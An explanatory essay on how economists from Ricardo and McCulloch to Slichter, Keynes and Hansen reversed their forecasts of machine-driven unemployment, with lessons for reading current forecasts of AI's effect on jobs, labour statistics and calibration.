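# Economists' reversals on machine-driven unemployment, and what they teach forecasters of AI's effect on work

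## What a forecast of machine-driven unemployment claims, and what counts as reversing it

Technological unemployment arises when machines replace labour faster than the displaced workers find other work. Economists have argued about it since the Industrial Revolution. Some expected machinery to leave more and more people without work, while others held to compensation theory, the claim that the market creates enough new employment to absorb displaced workers. A few have held both views in turn, beginning with the English economist David Ricardo, who in 1821 withdrew his earlier opinion that machinery was a general good. Artificial intelligence has prompted new forecasts on both sides, and some people have again changed their minds.

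To judge whether someone has changed their mind, we need to know what they originally predicted. That is hard to tell, because "machines will take the jobs" combines several predictions.

### Capability, adoption and effect

A forecast of machine-driven unemployment combines claims about what machines can do, how fast firms will adopt them, and what then happens to work. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. For example, translation software may match a professional translator, but courts may still require a sworn human. If agencies adopt the software, cheaper translation may bring in so many new customers that nobody loses a job.

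Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call such predictions "joint forecasts", and they designed a survey to separate the parts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they gave 69 economists, along with several other groups, three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. They told respondents that the descriptions covered capabilities and not adoption, then asked what the US economy would look like in each case. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 per cent. Yet the median forecast of unemployment in 2030 was 5 per cent under both slow and moderate progress, and 6 per cent under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In explaining their growth forecasts, economists most often cited slow diffusion, such as the decades that electrification, cars and personal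 computers took to show up in productivity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can do most office work by 2030, a 40 per cent chance that most firms adopt it if it can, and a 20 per cent chance that unemployment passes 10 per cent if they do. Multiplied together, these give a 4 per cent chance of AI causing unemployment on that scale. If a demonstration then makes the forecaster certain that AI will have the capability, the joint probability doubles to 8 per cent. The forecaster has revised the forecast, but still thinks mass unemployment unlikely and has not changed their economic views about whether firms would adopt AI or how adoption would affect unemployment.

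The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts' disagreement was about AI's capabilities, but Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about its economic effects explained more of the variation in growth forecasts. *Productivity and Employment*, a 2026 Money and Banking commentary on how the US Federal Reserve should respond to AI, reports that disagreement about these effects accounts for roughly 16 per cent of the variance in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth, about 50 times the share from disagreement about capabilities. Most of the variance came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, and the figures are for growth, not jobs.

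The most common mistake is to read a measure of what a technology can do as a forecast of job loss. One such measure is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The best-known version counts a task as exposed if AI would halve the time it takes without loss of quality, while *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) uses the working time that current AI could save. An accountant with high exposure might lose the job, do it faster, or retrain, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the score does not distinguish these outcomes. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) compares its exposure measure for the American workforce to earthquake maps, which mark the zones at risk but do not give the date of the next earthquake.

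Several steps separate exposure from job loss. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) treats them as nested layers: developers build only some technical capabilities into tools, workers use only some of the tools, and even observed use does not prove that AI has become part of how the work gets done. Exposure scores are still informative. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that generative AI has spread across occupations roughly in line with the capabilities newer systems added. But people now use the scores to predict unemployment risk, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports that different scoring methods often lead to contradictory conclusions. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between a standard exposure score and the occupations their economists expected to grow.

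### Three effects on the demand for labour

Suppose, then, that the machine works and firms adopt it. What happens to work depends on three effects that pull in different directions.

If an insurance office has 100 clerks handling 10,000 claims a month and software takes over half of each clerk's work, 50 clerks can handle the same number of claims. The loss of the other 50 jobs is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over tasks that people did.

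Handling a claim now costs less. The office cuts its fees, wins clients and handles 13,000 claims, which takes 65 clerks, so 15 jobs come back. The clients spend some of their savings elsewhere, which creates, say, 10 jobs in restaurants and building firms. These 25 jobs are the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production raises output and spending. The office also needs 20 people for new work, auditing the software's decisions and hearing appeals. These 20 jobs are the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

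The sum is 100 − 50 + 25 + 20 = 95, a net loss of five jobs. If the cheaper service had drawn 14,000 claims instead of 13,000, the total would have been 100, and at 15,000 it would have been 105. So two forecasters can agree on everything the software does and still disagree about whether it creates or destroys jobs, because they expect customers to respond differently to a lower price.

They can also misunderstand each other. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, saying that AI "will eliminate jobs". In the insurance office, that is true at every one of these volumes, including the one where total employment rises. Timing adds to the confusion, because the 50 clerks may leave within a year while the new clients, restaurants and audit posts take five years to appear, and not every clerk can become an auditor. Technological unemployment is the joblessness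 that results.

Optimists rely on the productivity effect. They call the opposite view the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of supposing that the economy contains a fixed amount of work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, accept that human wants may be endless but deny that this guarantees employment, since sufficiently advanced machines could satisfy those wants without workers. They are hopeful for a narrower reason, which is that people want some things, such as coaching, teaching or hospitality, from other people. The historical record also does not show that the effects cancel out automatically. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades, and found faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth than in earlier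 decades.

### Unemployment is one outcome among several

A forecaster who gets the net effect right may still look for it in the wrong statistic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in its *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, counts people as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. It counts them as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work, and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. Everyone else is outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, and the labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work.

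Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 595 work and 25 are looking for work. Machines then remove ten full-time jobs' worth of labour. The same loss can take at least four forms:

| What happens | Employed | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Where the loss appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 595 | 4.0% | 62.0% | |
| Ten people lose their jobs and look for others | 585 | 5.6% | 62.0% | Unemployment |
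| Ten people lose their jobs and stop looking | 585 | 4.1% | 61.0% | Participation |
| Everyone works about 40 minutes less a week | 595 | 4.0% | 62.0% | Hours |
| Wages fall until employers keep everyone on | 595 | 4.0% | 62.0% | Pay and, usually, labour's share of income |

When the ten give up looking, the unemployment rate barely moves, and only because the labour force has shrunk. If ten of the 25 jobseekers had given up instead, the rate would have fallen to 2.5 per cent without anyone finding a job.

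Something like this happened in the American figures for November 2026, though not necessarily because of AI. Employers shed 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The participation rate fell by a tenth of a point to 61.8 per cent (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*). One month is weak evidence, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet.

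BLS also publishes broader rates that correct part of the problem. One of them, U-4, adds discouraged workers, whom BLS records as having stopped looking because they believe no job exists for them. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* gives the formula, which adds discouraged workers to both the unemployed and the labour force. If all ten people in the table's third row are discouraged, U-4 is 35 out of 620, or 5.6 per cent, the same as the ordinary rate would have been had they kept looking. However, a displaced worker who retires early appears in neither U-4 nor the ordinary rate. U-6, a still wider rate, includes part-timers who want full-time work, so it captures some lost hours.

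Working hours can fall far without anyone becoming unemployed. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, cite estimates that the average worker in the industrial West worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. They distinguish the average amount of work from its distribution, which has been uneven. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one.

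A forecast can sound mild or alarming depending on the statistic chosen. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected unemployment in 2050 to be 5 per cent after slow AI progress and 6 per cent after rapid progress. For labour force participation they expected 59.2 and 55.0 per cent, a gap that the researchers translate into roughly 10 million people. For labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, they expected 52 and 45 per cent. Labour's share may also give an earlier warning. According to Money and Banking, the economists expected it to differ by several points between the two scenarios as soon as 2030, when unemployment and participation would hardly differ.

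### The test for a reversal

A reversal is a dated public statement that contradicts the same person's earlier forecast of the same quantity. The simplest test is to ask whether both statements could come true. If they could, the person has added to the earlier forecast or moved on to another subject, but has not reversed.

Suppose an economist said in 2024 that AI would not push US unemployment above 6 per cent by 2030. Here are some things the same economist might say in 2026:

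| Later statement | Could both come true? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will push unemployment above 10% by 2045." | Yes | The horizon |
| "We should worry far more about the clerks who lose out." | Yes | The emphasis |
| "AI will cut participation by three points by 2030." | Yes | The outcome measured |
| "If AI can do nearly everything by 2028, unemployment will pass 10% by 2030." | Yes | The condition |
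| "AI will push unemployment above 8% by 2030." | No | The forecast: a reversal |

Changes of time horizon cause the most trouble in old texts. Mokyr and colleagues show that many early writers on machinery conceded harm in the short run and promised gains in the long run, so a selective reader can quote the same writer on either side. The modern equivalent is a change of outcome. A person can move from "unemployment will stay low" to "many people will stop working" without giving up the first statement.

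Hedged language makes the test harder to apply. If someone said that machines *could* cause mass unemployment, only a later statement that they cannot would contradict it. When forecasters state probabilities, a workable rule is to treat crossing 50 per cent as a reversal. A move from 10 to 70 per cent counts because the forecaster now expects what they earlier did not, whereas a move from 10 to 20 per cent is an ordinary revision.

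### What prompts a change of mind

A signal is whatever prompted the forecaster to revise. Five kinds recur, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A new argument can change a forecast without any new fact. For instance, a forecaster may notice that the productivity effect is weaker than they had assumed if customers hardly respond to lower prices. Such arguments can show that a loss of jobs is possible, but they seldom show how large it would be. Karger and colleagues observe that standard economic models do not determine the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment.

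New labour data are direct evidence of the outcome, but they arrive late and statisticians revise them. The November 2026 report cut the earlier estimates of job gains for September and October by 78,000. Estimates of how far the economy is running above or below capacity are even less reliable. Money and Banking found an average revision of 1.2 percentage points over 111 quarters, and the first estimate had the wrong sign in 21 of those quarters.

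A program passing a professional examination is evidence about what machines can do. It leaves two questions as uncertain as before, namely how widely employers will adopt such programs and how that will affect employment. Such demonstrations are vivid and often decisive for the people who see them, but a forecaster who goes straight from one to an unemployment figure has skipped both questions.

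Forecasters are least likely to name the business cycle as the signal behind their forecast. Mokyr and colleagues note that anxiety about technology has often appeared when growth was slowing. In a recession, unemployment rises because people and firms spend less, but it is easy to blame the newest machine. Mokyr and colleagues suspect that some economists blamed technology in this way after 2007, when weak demand was a more plausible explanation. One check is whether a forecaster's alarm fades when the economy recovers, even though the machines are still there.

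Lastly, the speaker's interests may change with a new employer, a grant, a product to sell or a public office. The later forecast may still be right, but the change of mind is then weaker evidence about machines. Disclosure helps readers allow for this. Karger and colleagues name the philanthropic funder of their survey, and one of the economists behind Money and Banking discloses a seat on an expert panel whose forecasts the commentary cites.

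Several signals can arrive at once, such as a recession and a striking new machine, and the forecaster's own explanation for a revision may leave one out. Dates help rule out some causes, since whatever prompted the revision must have come before it.

### Calibration and base rates

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 of them should happen. Calibration also applies to ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports "80 per cent credible intervals". A well-calibrated forecaster's 80 per cent intervals contain the true value about eight times in ten.

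A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If new machines had produced lasting mass unemployment in none of ten earlier episodes, a forecaster would start from a low probability and need strong evidence to raise it. The dispute is then about which cases are comparable, because the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or make decisions.

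## Ricardo, McCulloch and the machinery question, 1817–1848

David Ricardo, the first famous economist to reverse himself on machinery, started out as an optimist, and the machines of his youth gave him reason to be one. In the early eighteenth century, it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for hand-loom weavers. People could learn weaving quickly and do it at home, and the trade paid well and took in thousands of workers, including former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that Ricardo formed his early views during this "golden age" of weaving.

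Ricardo published almost nothing on the subject before 1821, apart from a remark in an 1815 essay that machinery tends to raise real wages. He later explained how he had reasoned in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and customers want only twice as many, half the stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner wants a return on it. Since people's appetite for conveniences and ornaments has no limit, the owner will use the capital to hire as many workers as before to make something else. Wages don't fall but prices do, so workers gain along with everyone else. On this view, the productivity effect always fully offsets the displacement effect.

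Ricardo took this view into Parliament. In December 1819 the House of Commons debated a plan by Robert Owen, a mill owner, to settle the poor in villages where they would farm with spades instead of ploughs. Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament* reprints the speech in which Ricardo told the House that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He thought Owen's scheme impractical but voted for a committee to look into spade farming, a motion that lost by 141 votes to 16, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Three months later he made the claim more strongly in a letter, writing that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour".

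### The £20,000 example

The third edition of Ricardo's *Principles* went on sale in May 1821 with a new chapter, "On Machinery". He began it by admitting that his opinions had changed considerably. He still thought machinery benefited landlords and capitalists, but he now believed that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to the workers.

To prove it, Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who both farms and manufactures necessities. The capitalist has put £7,000 into buildings and tools, which Ricardo called fixed capital. The other £13,000 is circulating capital, a stock of food and necessities with which he pays his workers. Profits are 10 per cent.

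In an ordinary year the workers consume the £13,000 of necessities and produce £15,000 worth. The capitalist spends the extra £2,000 on himself and begins the next year with £13,000.

The next year he sets half the workers to building a machine. He pays the same wages, and everyone still has a job. The machine is worth £7,500, and the other half of the workers produce £7,500 of necessities. Counting his £7,000 of buildings and tools, he ends the year with £22,000, as he would have without the machine. But only the necessities can be used to pay wages, and he takes his usual £2,000 of profit out of them, leaving £5,500.

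So in the third year he can hire only as many workers as £5,500 will support. With the machine's help, they need to produce just £7,500 of necessities to replace their wages and give him his £2,000 profit.

| Year | Wages paid | Necessities produced | Capitalist's profit | Left for next year's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £13,000 | £15,000 | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Building the machine | £13,000 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |
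| Using the machine | £5,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |

If a worker earned £25 a year, a figure Ricardo did not give, the capitalist would employ 520 people in each of the first two years and 220 in the third. The jobs disappear a year after the decision to build the machine, so anyone who looked at employment during construction would have seen no change. Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* retold the example in 1830, using numbers of men. An employer with wages for 26 men has ten of them build a machine. Seven men can then work it to produce wages for 13. The employer is as well off as before but now hires only 13 men.

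Ricardo said his mistake had been to assume that whenever net income grew, gross income would grow too. Net income is what remains for profit and rent after the year's outlay, and gross income is the whole year's product. The number of workers a country can employ depends on gross income, which in his example falls from £15,000 to £7,500 while net income stays at £2,000. The capitalist cares only about his profit, so he has no reason not to adopt the machinery. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy".

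Ricardo offered a good deal of reassurance in the same chapter. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he wrote that in practice inventions arrive gradually and are funded by new savings instead of capital that already employs people. Cheaper goods also let capitalists save more, and he expected these savings "soon" to restore the demand for labour. How soon depends on how much they save. If the capitalist in the example saved £1,000 a year, replacing the missing £7,500 would take seven and a half years. Ricardo did not want the state to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

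### What changed Ricardo's mind

Letters show fairly closely when Ricardo changed his mind. Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, set them out in his introduction, published by Liberty Fund as *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. Ricardo apparently still held his old view on 29 November 1820. By 12 March 1821 his friend and rival Thomas Malthus was telling the Swiss economist Sismondi that Ricardo had altered it.

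John Barton's 1817 pamphlet is an obvious candidate for the cause of Ricardo's change of mind. Barton argued that the demand for labour does not always grow as fast as wealth, because employers may spend their savings on machines that produce the same output with fewer workers. Ricardo rejected the argument when Barton put it to him by letter that year, but he quoted the pamphlet with approval in 1821.

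Barton's argument seems to have reached Ricardo late, through his opponent Malthus, who quoted Barton in a book of 1820 and accepted the point for single firms but not for whole nations. That autumn Ricardo wrote notes on Malthus's book in which his position began to change. He wrote that the demand for labour depends on the part of capital that pays wages, and that capital turned into machinery creates little of it. In another note he asked whether replacing men with horses would not greatly reduce the demand for labour. The diarist Mallet, who had raised an objection over dinner at Ricardo's table in about 1820, recorded that Ricardo later credited it with making him reconsider.

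The notes lack the final step, that a profitable machine can shrink the total product, which Ricardo shows in the £20,000 example. He told a correspondent that the new truths were as demonstrable as those of geometry and that he was astonished to have missed them for so long. This suggests that he changed his mind because of a proof rather than news of events.

Acemoglu and Johnson think events, above all the ruin of the hand-loom weavers, are more likely than Barton's argument to have changed Ricardo's mind, because he had already considered and dismissed that argument in 1817. A weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its purchasing power more than halved. Over roughly the same years, the number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, as Ricardo entered Parliament and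 joined a committee on poor relief. In August 1819, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, the authorities violently broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester.

The timing does not fit this account well. Most of the fall in weavers' pay, and Peterloo, came before Ricardo's speech of December 1819. In that speech he said that the country needed a demand for labour, so he knew about the distress and still did not blame machines for it. Cannan also notes that the poor-relief committee heard little evidence, so it is doubtful that Ricardo learned about the effects of power looms there. In the chapter itself, he reasons from an imaginary farmer and clothier and gives no figures for weavers' wages.

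Ricardo's opposition to helping the weavers is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took the same line before and after his reversal. In June 1820, when an MP proposed taxing power looms and giving land to unemployed weavers, he answered that government interference would do mischief. In May 1823, during a debate on a petition from the hand-loom weavers of Stockport, Hansard records him saying that machinery harmed "the working classes generally" and that he would not tolerate any law against it. Distress may have made him readier to listen in 1820, but the evidence suggests that an argument changed his mind. He kept to the new view until his death that September, though he was no less sure of his science. Nine days before the Stockport debate, he had told the House that "the principles of true political economy never changed".

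### McCulloch goes the other way

Ricardo had written to J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and his most energetic disciple, that machinery never diminishes the demand for labour. In January 1820 McCulloch had reviewed Barton's pamphlet in the *Edinburgh Review* and largely agreed with it. He reasoned that a machine must displace more circulating capital than it costs, or no one would build it, and so its "first effect" is to lower wages.

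Ricardo, who then still held his old opinion, wrote to correct him. According to Ishii (2018), *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, Ricardo argued that if a steam engine is only just cheaper than the workers it replaces, and its arrival pushes wages down, the next employer will find workers cheaper than an engine and hire them.

McCulloch conceded the point in March 1821, when he declared in the same journal that no improvement in machinery "can possibly diminish the demand for labour". He set out what later writers called compensation theory. Suppose the price of cotton goods falls by nine-tenths, and a tenth of the labour can now make the old quantity. McCulloch argued that the other nine-tenths of the workers would not stay idle, because people would either buy far more cotton at the lower price or spend the savings on other goods, whose makers would then need more workers.

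McCulloch's reversal was narrower than Ricardo's. Ishii shows that McCulloch had always believed that machinery benefits everyone in the end. In 1820 he expected wages to fall first and rise later, and he blamed heavy taxes for the workers' present troubles. In 1821 he dropped the claim that wages would fall at first. He still allowed for an interval in which workers moved to their new trades, but he no longer thought that it affected the total demand for labour. This view, which he adopted as a concession to his teacher Ricardo, has lasted. Cultivar's *Technology and Unemployment* describes compensation theory as still the "default" view of most economists.

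McCulloch's article on machinery had hardly appeared when Ricardo, his teacher, abandoned the position that had prompted it. McCulloch was furious, and wrote to him on 5 June 1821 that nothing could do more harm than an economist of the highest reputation defending one set of opinions one day and surrendering them the next. He said such quarrels had persuaded many people that political economy was "a thing of fudge". He also accused Ricardo of joining Malthus and Sismondi, who believed that an economy could produce more goods than it could sell. Ricardo replied that he was describing a country with fewer goods and fewer people able to buy them, and McCulloch apologised for the mistake.

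McCulloch kept his main objection, which is a good one. If machines reduced the quantity of cotton cloth, its price would have to rise, but manufacturers install machines to sell more cheaply. He later added a point about risk. On Ricardo's reasoning, as McCulloch read it, a man who spends £10,000 on workers and earns £1,000 of profit would be content to replace them all with a machine that produced only the £1,000, one-eleventh of the former output. But a change of fashion could destroy the money tied up in a machine, so nobody would buy one merely to earn the same profit as before. Ricardo's capitalist needs some further gain, and the example gives no source for it.

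### John Stuart Mill in 1848

Wassily Leontief, who himself grew more alarmed about machines late in life, said that John Stuart Mill had also changed his mind, but Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) gives little support to this. Mill accepted that turning circulating capital into fixed capital must hurt workers, at least for a time, and he doubted the usual argument that cheaper goods quickly bring jobs back. But he thought improvements seldom if ever harm workers as a class, because in practice they come gradually and out of new savings. Both points are already in Ricardo's chapter, and they are compatible. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, accordingly counts Mill among the readers who found in that chapter an answer to working-class opposition to machinery.

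Mill belongs on the list of reversals only if there is an earlier, dated statement in which he says that machinery could not hurt workers even temporarily. His well-known recantation in 1869 concerned a different doctrine, that a fixed fund determines the general level of wages.

### Was Ricardo right?

Economists have argued about the chapter ever since. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that Ricardo had left out what happens after workers are dismissed. In his account, they compete for jobs and drive wages down, and other employers then find it profitable to use more labour, so total output ends up higher than before and workers stay employed but may earn less. He sent a paper on the subject to the *Economic Journal* in 1924, but its editor, John Maynard Keynes, rejected it. Wicksell's objection closely resembles the one that Ricardo put to McCulloch in March 1820, before Ricardo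 changed his mind.

Paul Samuelson took Ricardo's side in a 1989 article, "Ricardo Was Right!". Critics had claimed that a competitive market could not produce Ricardo's result because such a market wastes nothing. Samuelson answered that they had misread Ricardo, because an efficient economy can still leave workers worse off. He praised Ricardo's chapter for spoiling a false ideology of laissez-faire, though he too thought the unemployment it described was short-run. In a book on Ricardo published the same year, Michio Morishima denied that introducing machinery creates unemployment at all.

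Morishima's denial is hard to reconcile with the figures in the example, which leave workers redundant. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, tested whether those figures are consistent in a modern model of production, and found that they are under strong assumptions. The machine must suit only one grade of land, and not the poorest grade in use. Farmers then expect an extra profit from the machine, which answers McCulloch's objection that they would have no reason to buy it. Once they have it, competition passes the gain to the landlords as higher rent, profits return to 10 per cent, and employment falls as Ricardo said. What happens next depends on how the landlords spend the extra rent. In a version where they spend it on a luxury that workers make by hand, total employment recovers once the extra rent reaches 8,250 on Ricardo's scale.

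Meacci (2008) makes a more radical criticism in *The Machinery Question*, arguing that the chapter is not about technological unemployment. The capitalist's workers lose their jobs because he builds a machine without saving anything extra to pay for it, and they would lose them even if the new machine were identical to the old ones. Ricardo had earlier been thinking of machines that already existed, so Meacci regards his recantation as unnecessary. This is a fair account of the arithmetic, but the chapter, in which machinery often reduces the demand for labour, still contradicts the 1820 letter, in which it "never" does.

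Hollander calls the about-turn only "apparent", because Ricardo seems to take both sides even within the one chapter. He does so across the book as well, writing in a chapter on trade in the same edition that inventions of machinery add to the general happiness. Hollander's case is strong for the long run, since Ricardo still expected new savings to restore employment. But in 1820 Ricardo had ruled out even a temporary fall in the demand for labour, and in 1821 he gave a worked example of one. He therefore reversed his view on whether machines can cause unemployment, though he never forecast that they would do so permanently.

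### Wages and work up to the 1840s

Britain did not suffer mass unemployment in these decades. Acemoglu and Johnson describe output and employment growing across a wide range of industries, with people leaving farming for the expanding sectors. Cotton grew fastest. Between 1806 and 1820, its factory workforce rose from 90,000 to 126,000 and the number of hand-loom weavers from 184,000 to 240,000. Annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. McCulloch was therefore right that machines in practice increase the total product, and the mechanism in Ricardo's example, a fall in gross income, did not operate in the industry that had most alarmed people.

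McCulloch was wrong, however, that machinery could not reduce wages. Hand-loom weavers' pay kept falling after 1820, to 75 pence a week by 1830. Hansard's *Hand loom weavers*, from an 1835 debate, describes a weaver who earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 but only five shillings and sixpence in 1834, while working two more hours a day. Weavers who petitioned for relief had a motive to exaggerate, but the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found that people with no sympathy for them gave the same account. Factory workers' money wages barely moved between 1806 and 1820, but their purchasing power fell by about 10 per cent.

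The power loom cannot fully explain the earlier part of this collapse. In 1820 the factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, against 240,000 at hand looms. The trade was easy to enter and its numbers were still growing, so weavers were also competing with one another, and soldiers and sailors discharged after 1815 added to the supply of labour. Power looms spread widely only in the 1820s. By 1833 there were at least 100,000, but more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers remained. Some did not want to give up their independence for factory discipline, and Lancashire, where most of them lived, had little other work. The loss therefore appeared in pay, and a count of jobs would have missed it.

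Historians still disagree about how much workers as a whole gained. Estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, depending on the wage series and price index used. Historians agree that wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, when railway building began to create new kinds of work. Someone who began weaving at 15 in 1800 was about 50 by then. Even after that, cotton factory workers saw little increase until about 1850, and overcrowded towns exposed their families to cholera and typhus. Mokyr and colleagues observe that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

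## The Depression and the automation scare, 1927–1966

By the 1920s most economists sided with McCulloch and thought machines put only a few people, mainly older ones, out of work, and only temporarily. This view rested on Say's law, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say's principle that producing goods generates the income needed to buy them, so an economy as a whole cannot run short of customers. In a 1942 article quoted in EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), the economist Hans Neisser called technological unemployment "a stepchild of economic science" and wrote that most American textbooks avoided mentioning it.

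### The factory figures

New statistics reopened the question of whether machines cause unemployment while the American economy was still booming. In October 1925 the American Federation of Labor decided to tie its wage demands to productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had dropped a productivity project in 1924 for lack of money and staff, restarted it in 1926, and by July 1927 four sets of figures were out. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, 2010) traces the debate that followed to these figures, which showed that in some industries output per worker had risen while employment had fallen. The census had already counted fewer factory workers in 1923 than in 1919, and fewer still in 1925. In congressional hearings published as *Unemployment in the United States*, a speaker quoted a claim from a May 1930 address that these declines had "conjured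 up a new spectre".

The phrase "technological unemployment" apparently first appeared in February 1928, in a magazine article by Sumner Slichter, a labour economist then at Cornell. Slichter was not alarmed at first. In 1929 he argued that demand for workers could shrink in one industry and grow in others, and he called unemployment "primarily a price phenomenon". Wages had risen relative to the price of capital goods and interest rates had fallen, so employers had reason to replace workers even without new inventions. He also noticed that firms with poor sales mechanised to cut costs, so weak demand could itself lead to mechanisation.

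By 1932, deep in the Depression, Slichter had reversed this account. He treated labour-saving inventions as the fundamental cause of unemployment, and prices as the obstacle to displaced workers finding other jobs. He rejected as arbitrary the claim that technical progress frees enough purchasing power to replace every job it destroys. Wages, he wrote, were "a sluggish price", so when machines became cheaper and pay stayed the same, employers wanted fewer workers than were available.

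Slichter's two accounts give different causes for the same unemployment, so he reversed his diagnosis, though he quantified neither. Katselidis and colleagues suggest that the Depression may have prompted the change. If so, he was responding to the business cycle, which is weak evidence about machines' effect on employment.

Paul Douglas, an economist at the University of Chicago, defended Say's law on the other side of the debate in these years. In the 1930 hearings, *Unemployment in the United States*, he supported a bill that he expected to pool the supply of labour, so that firms would keep fewer part-time workers in reserve. That remedy fits the view that jobs exist and workers need help reaching them. By 1935, according to *The Institutionalist Reaction to Keynesian Economics* (Rutherford and DesRoches, 2008), he was strongly promoting underconsumption, the theory that depressions happen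 because households cannot afford what industry can make. Underconsumption is incompatible with Say's law, but Douglas had also drawn on underconsumptionist writers in earlier work, so the change was probably less abrupt than it looks. It concerned spending and had little to do with machines.

Some New Deal economists combined the two explanations. The statistician F. C. Mills had found that in the 1920s manufacturing productivity and profits rose while prices became less flexible. Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, concluded that companies had kept the gains from new technology as reserves instead of lowering prices, so consumers could not buy what the factories could produce. In the insurance office example, this means the displacement effect occurred but the office never cut its fees, so the productivity effect did not follow.

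### What Keynes forecast in 1930

In Britain, John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment "a new disease" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). In the next paragraph he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and the rest of the essay is about abundance.

His main prediction was that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That requires growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they took at the time. People might then satisfy their absolute needs, those they feel whatever their neighbours have, and solve or nearly solve the "economic problem".

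The fifteen-hour week is a more tentative part of the essay. Keynes believed that most people would still need some work to be contented, so he proposed sharing out whatever work remained. He thought a three-hour working day might postpone for a long time the problem of how people would occupy themselves. He did not forecast that people without jobs would be poor.

Keynes made a conditional forecast, which holds only if there are no important wars and no important increase in population. Both have since occurred. His hundred years end in 2030, and the 1,500 hours a year that Mokyr and colleagues give for 1998 come to about 29 a week.

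Keynes is a better example of a forecaster than of an economist who reversed his view. He presented machines as only one cause of the unemployment around him. In the same essay he blamed the world's banking system for keeping interest rates too high, and his *General Theory* of 1936 explained employment by the level of total spending.

### Alvin Hansen turns to spending

The American economist Alvin Hansen changed his views more. Backhouse (2017) traces the change from book to book in *From business cycle theory to the theory of employment*. In *Business Cycle Theory* (1927), Hansen argued that a shortage of purchasing power could not cause unemployment. He wrote the book for a competition to find the best critique of two underconsumptionists, William Foster and Waddill Catchings, which may help explain why he argued so firmly.

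Four years later, in *Institutional Frictions and Technological Unemployment*, Hansen (1931) found a fallacy in the reassuring half of the same doctrine, the argument that labour-saving improvements release purchasing power and so reabsorb displaced workers. He argued that reabsorption depended on circumstances, and examined what happened when prices fell, when firms held them up, and when credit and wages were restricted. His position was then close to Slichter's, and Katselidis and colleagues group the two together.

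Over the next few years Hansen gave spending a larger role. By 1934 he was describing business, consumers and government as three "faucets" through which purchasing power entered the economy. But he still expected recovery to come from lower costs and new technology, and he doubted that government spending could do much without frightening private investors.

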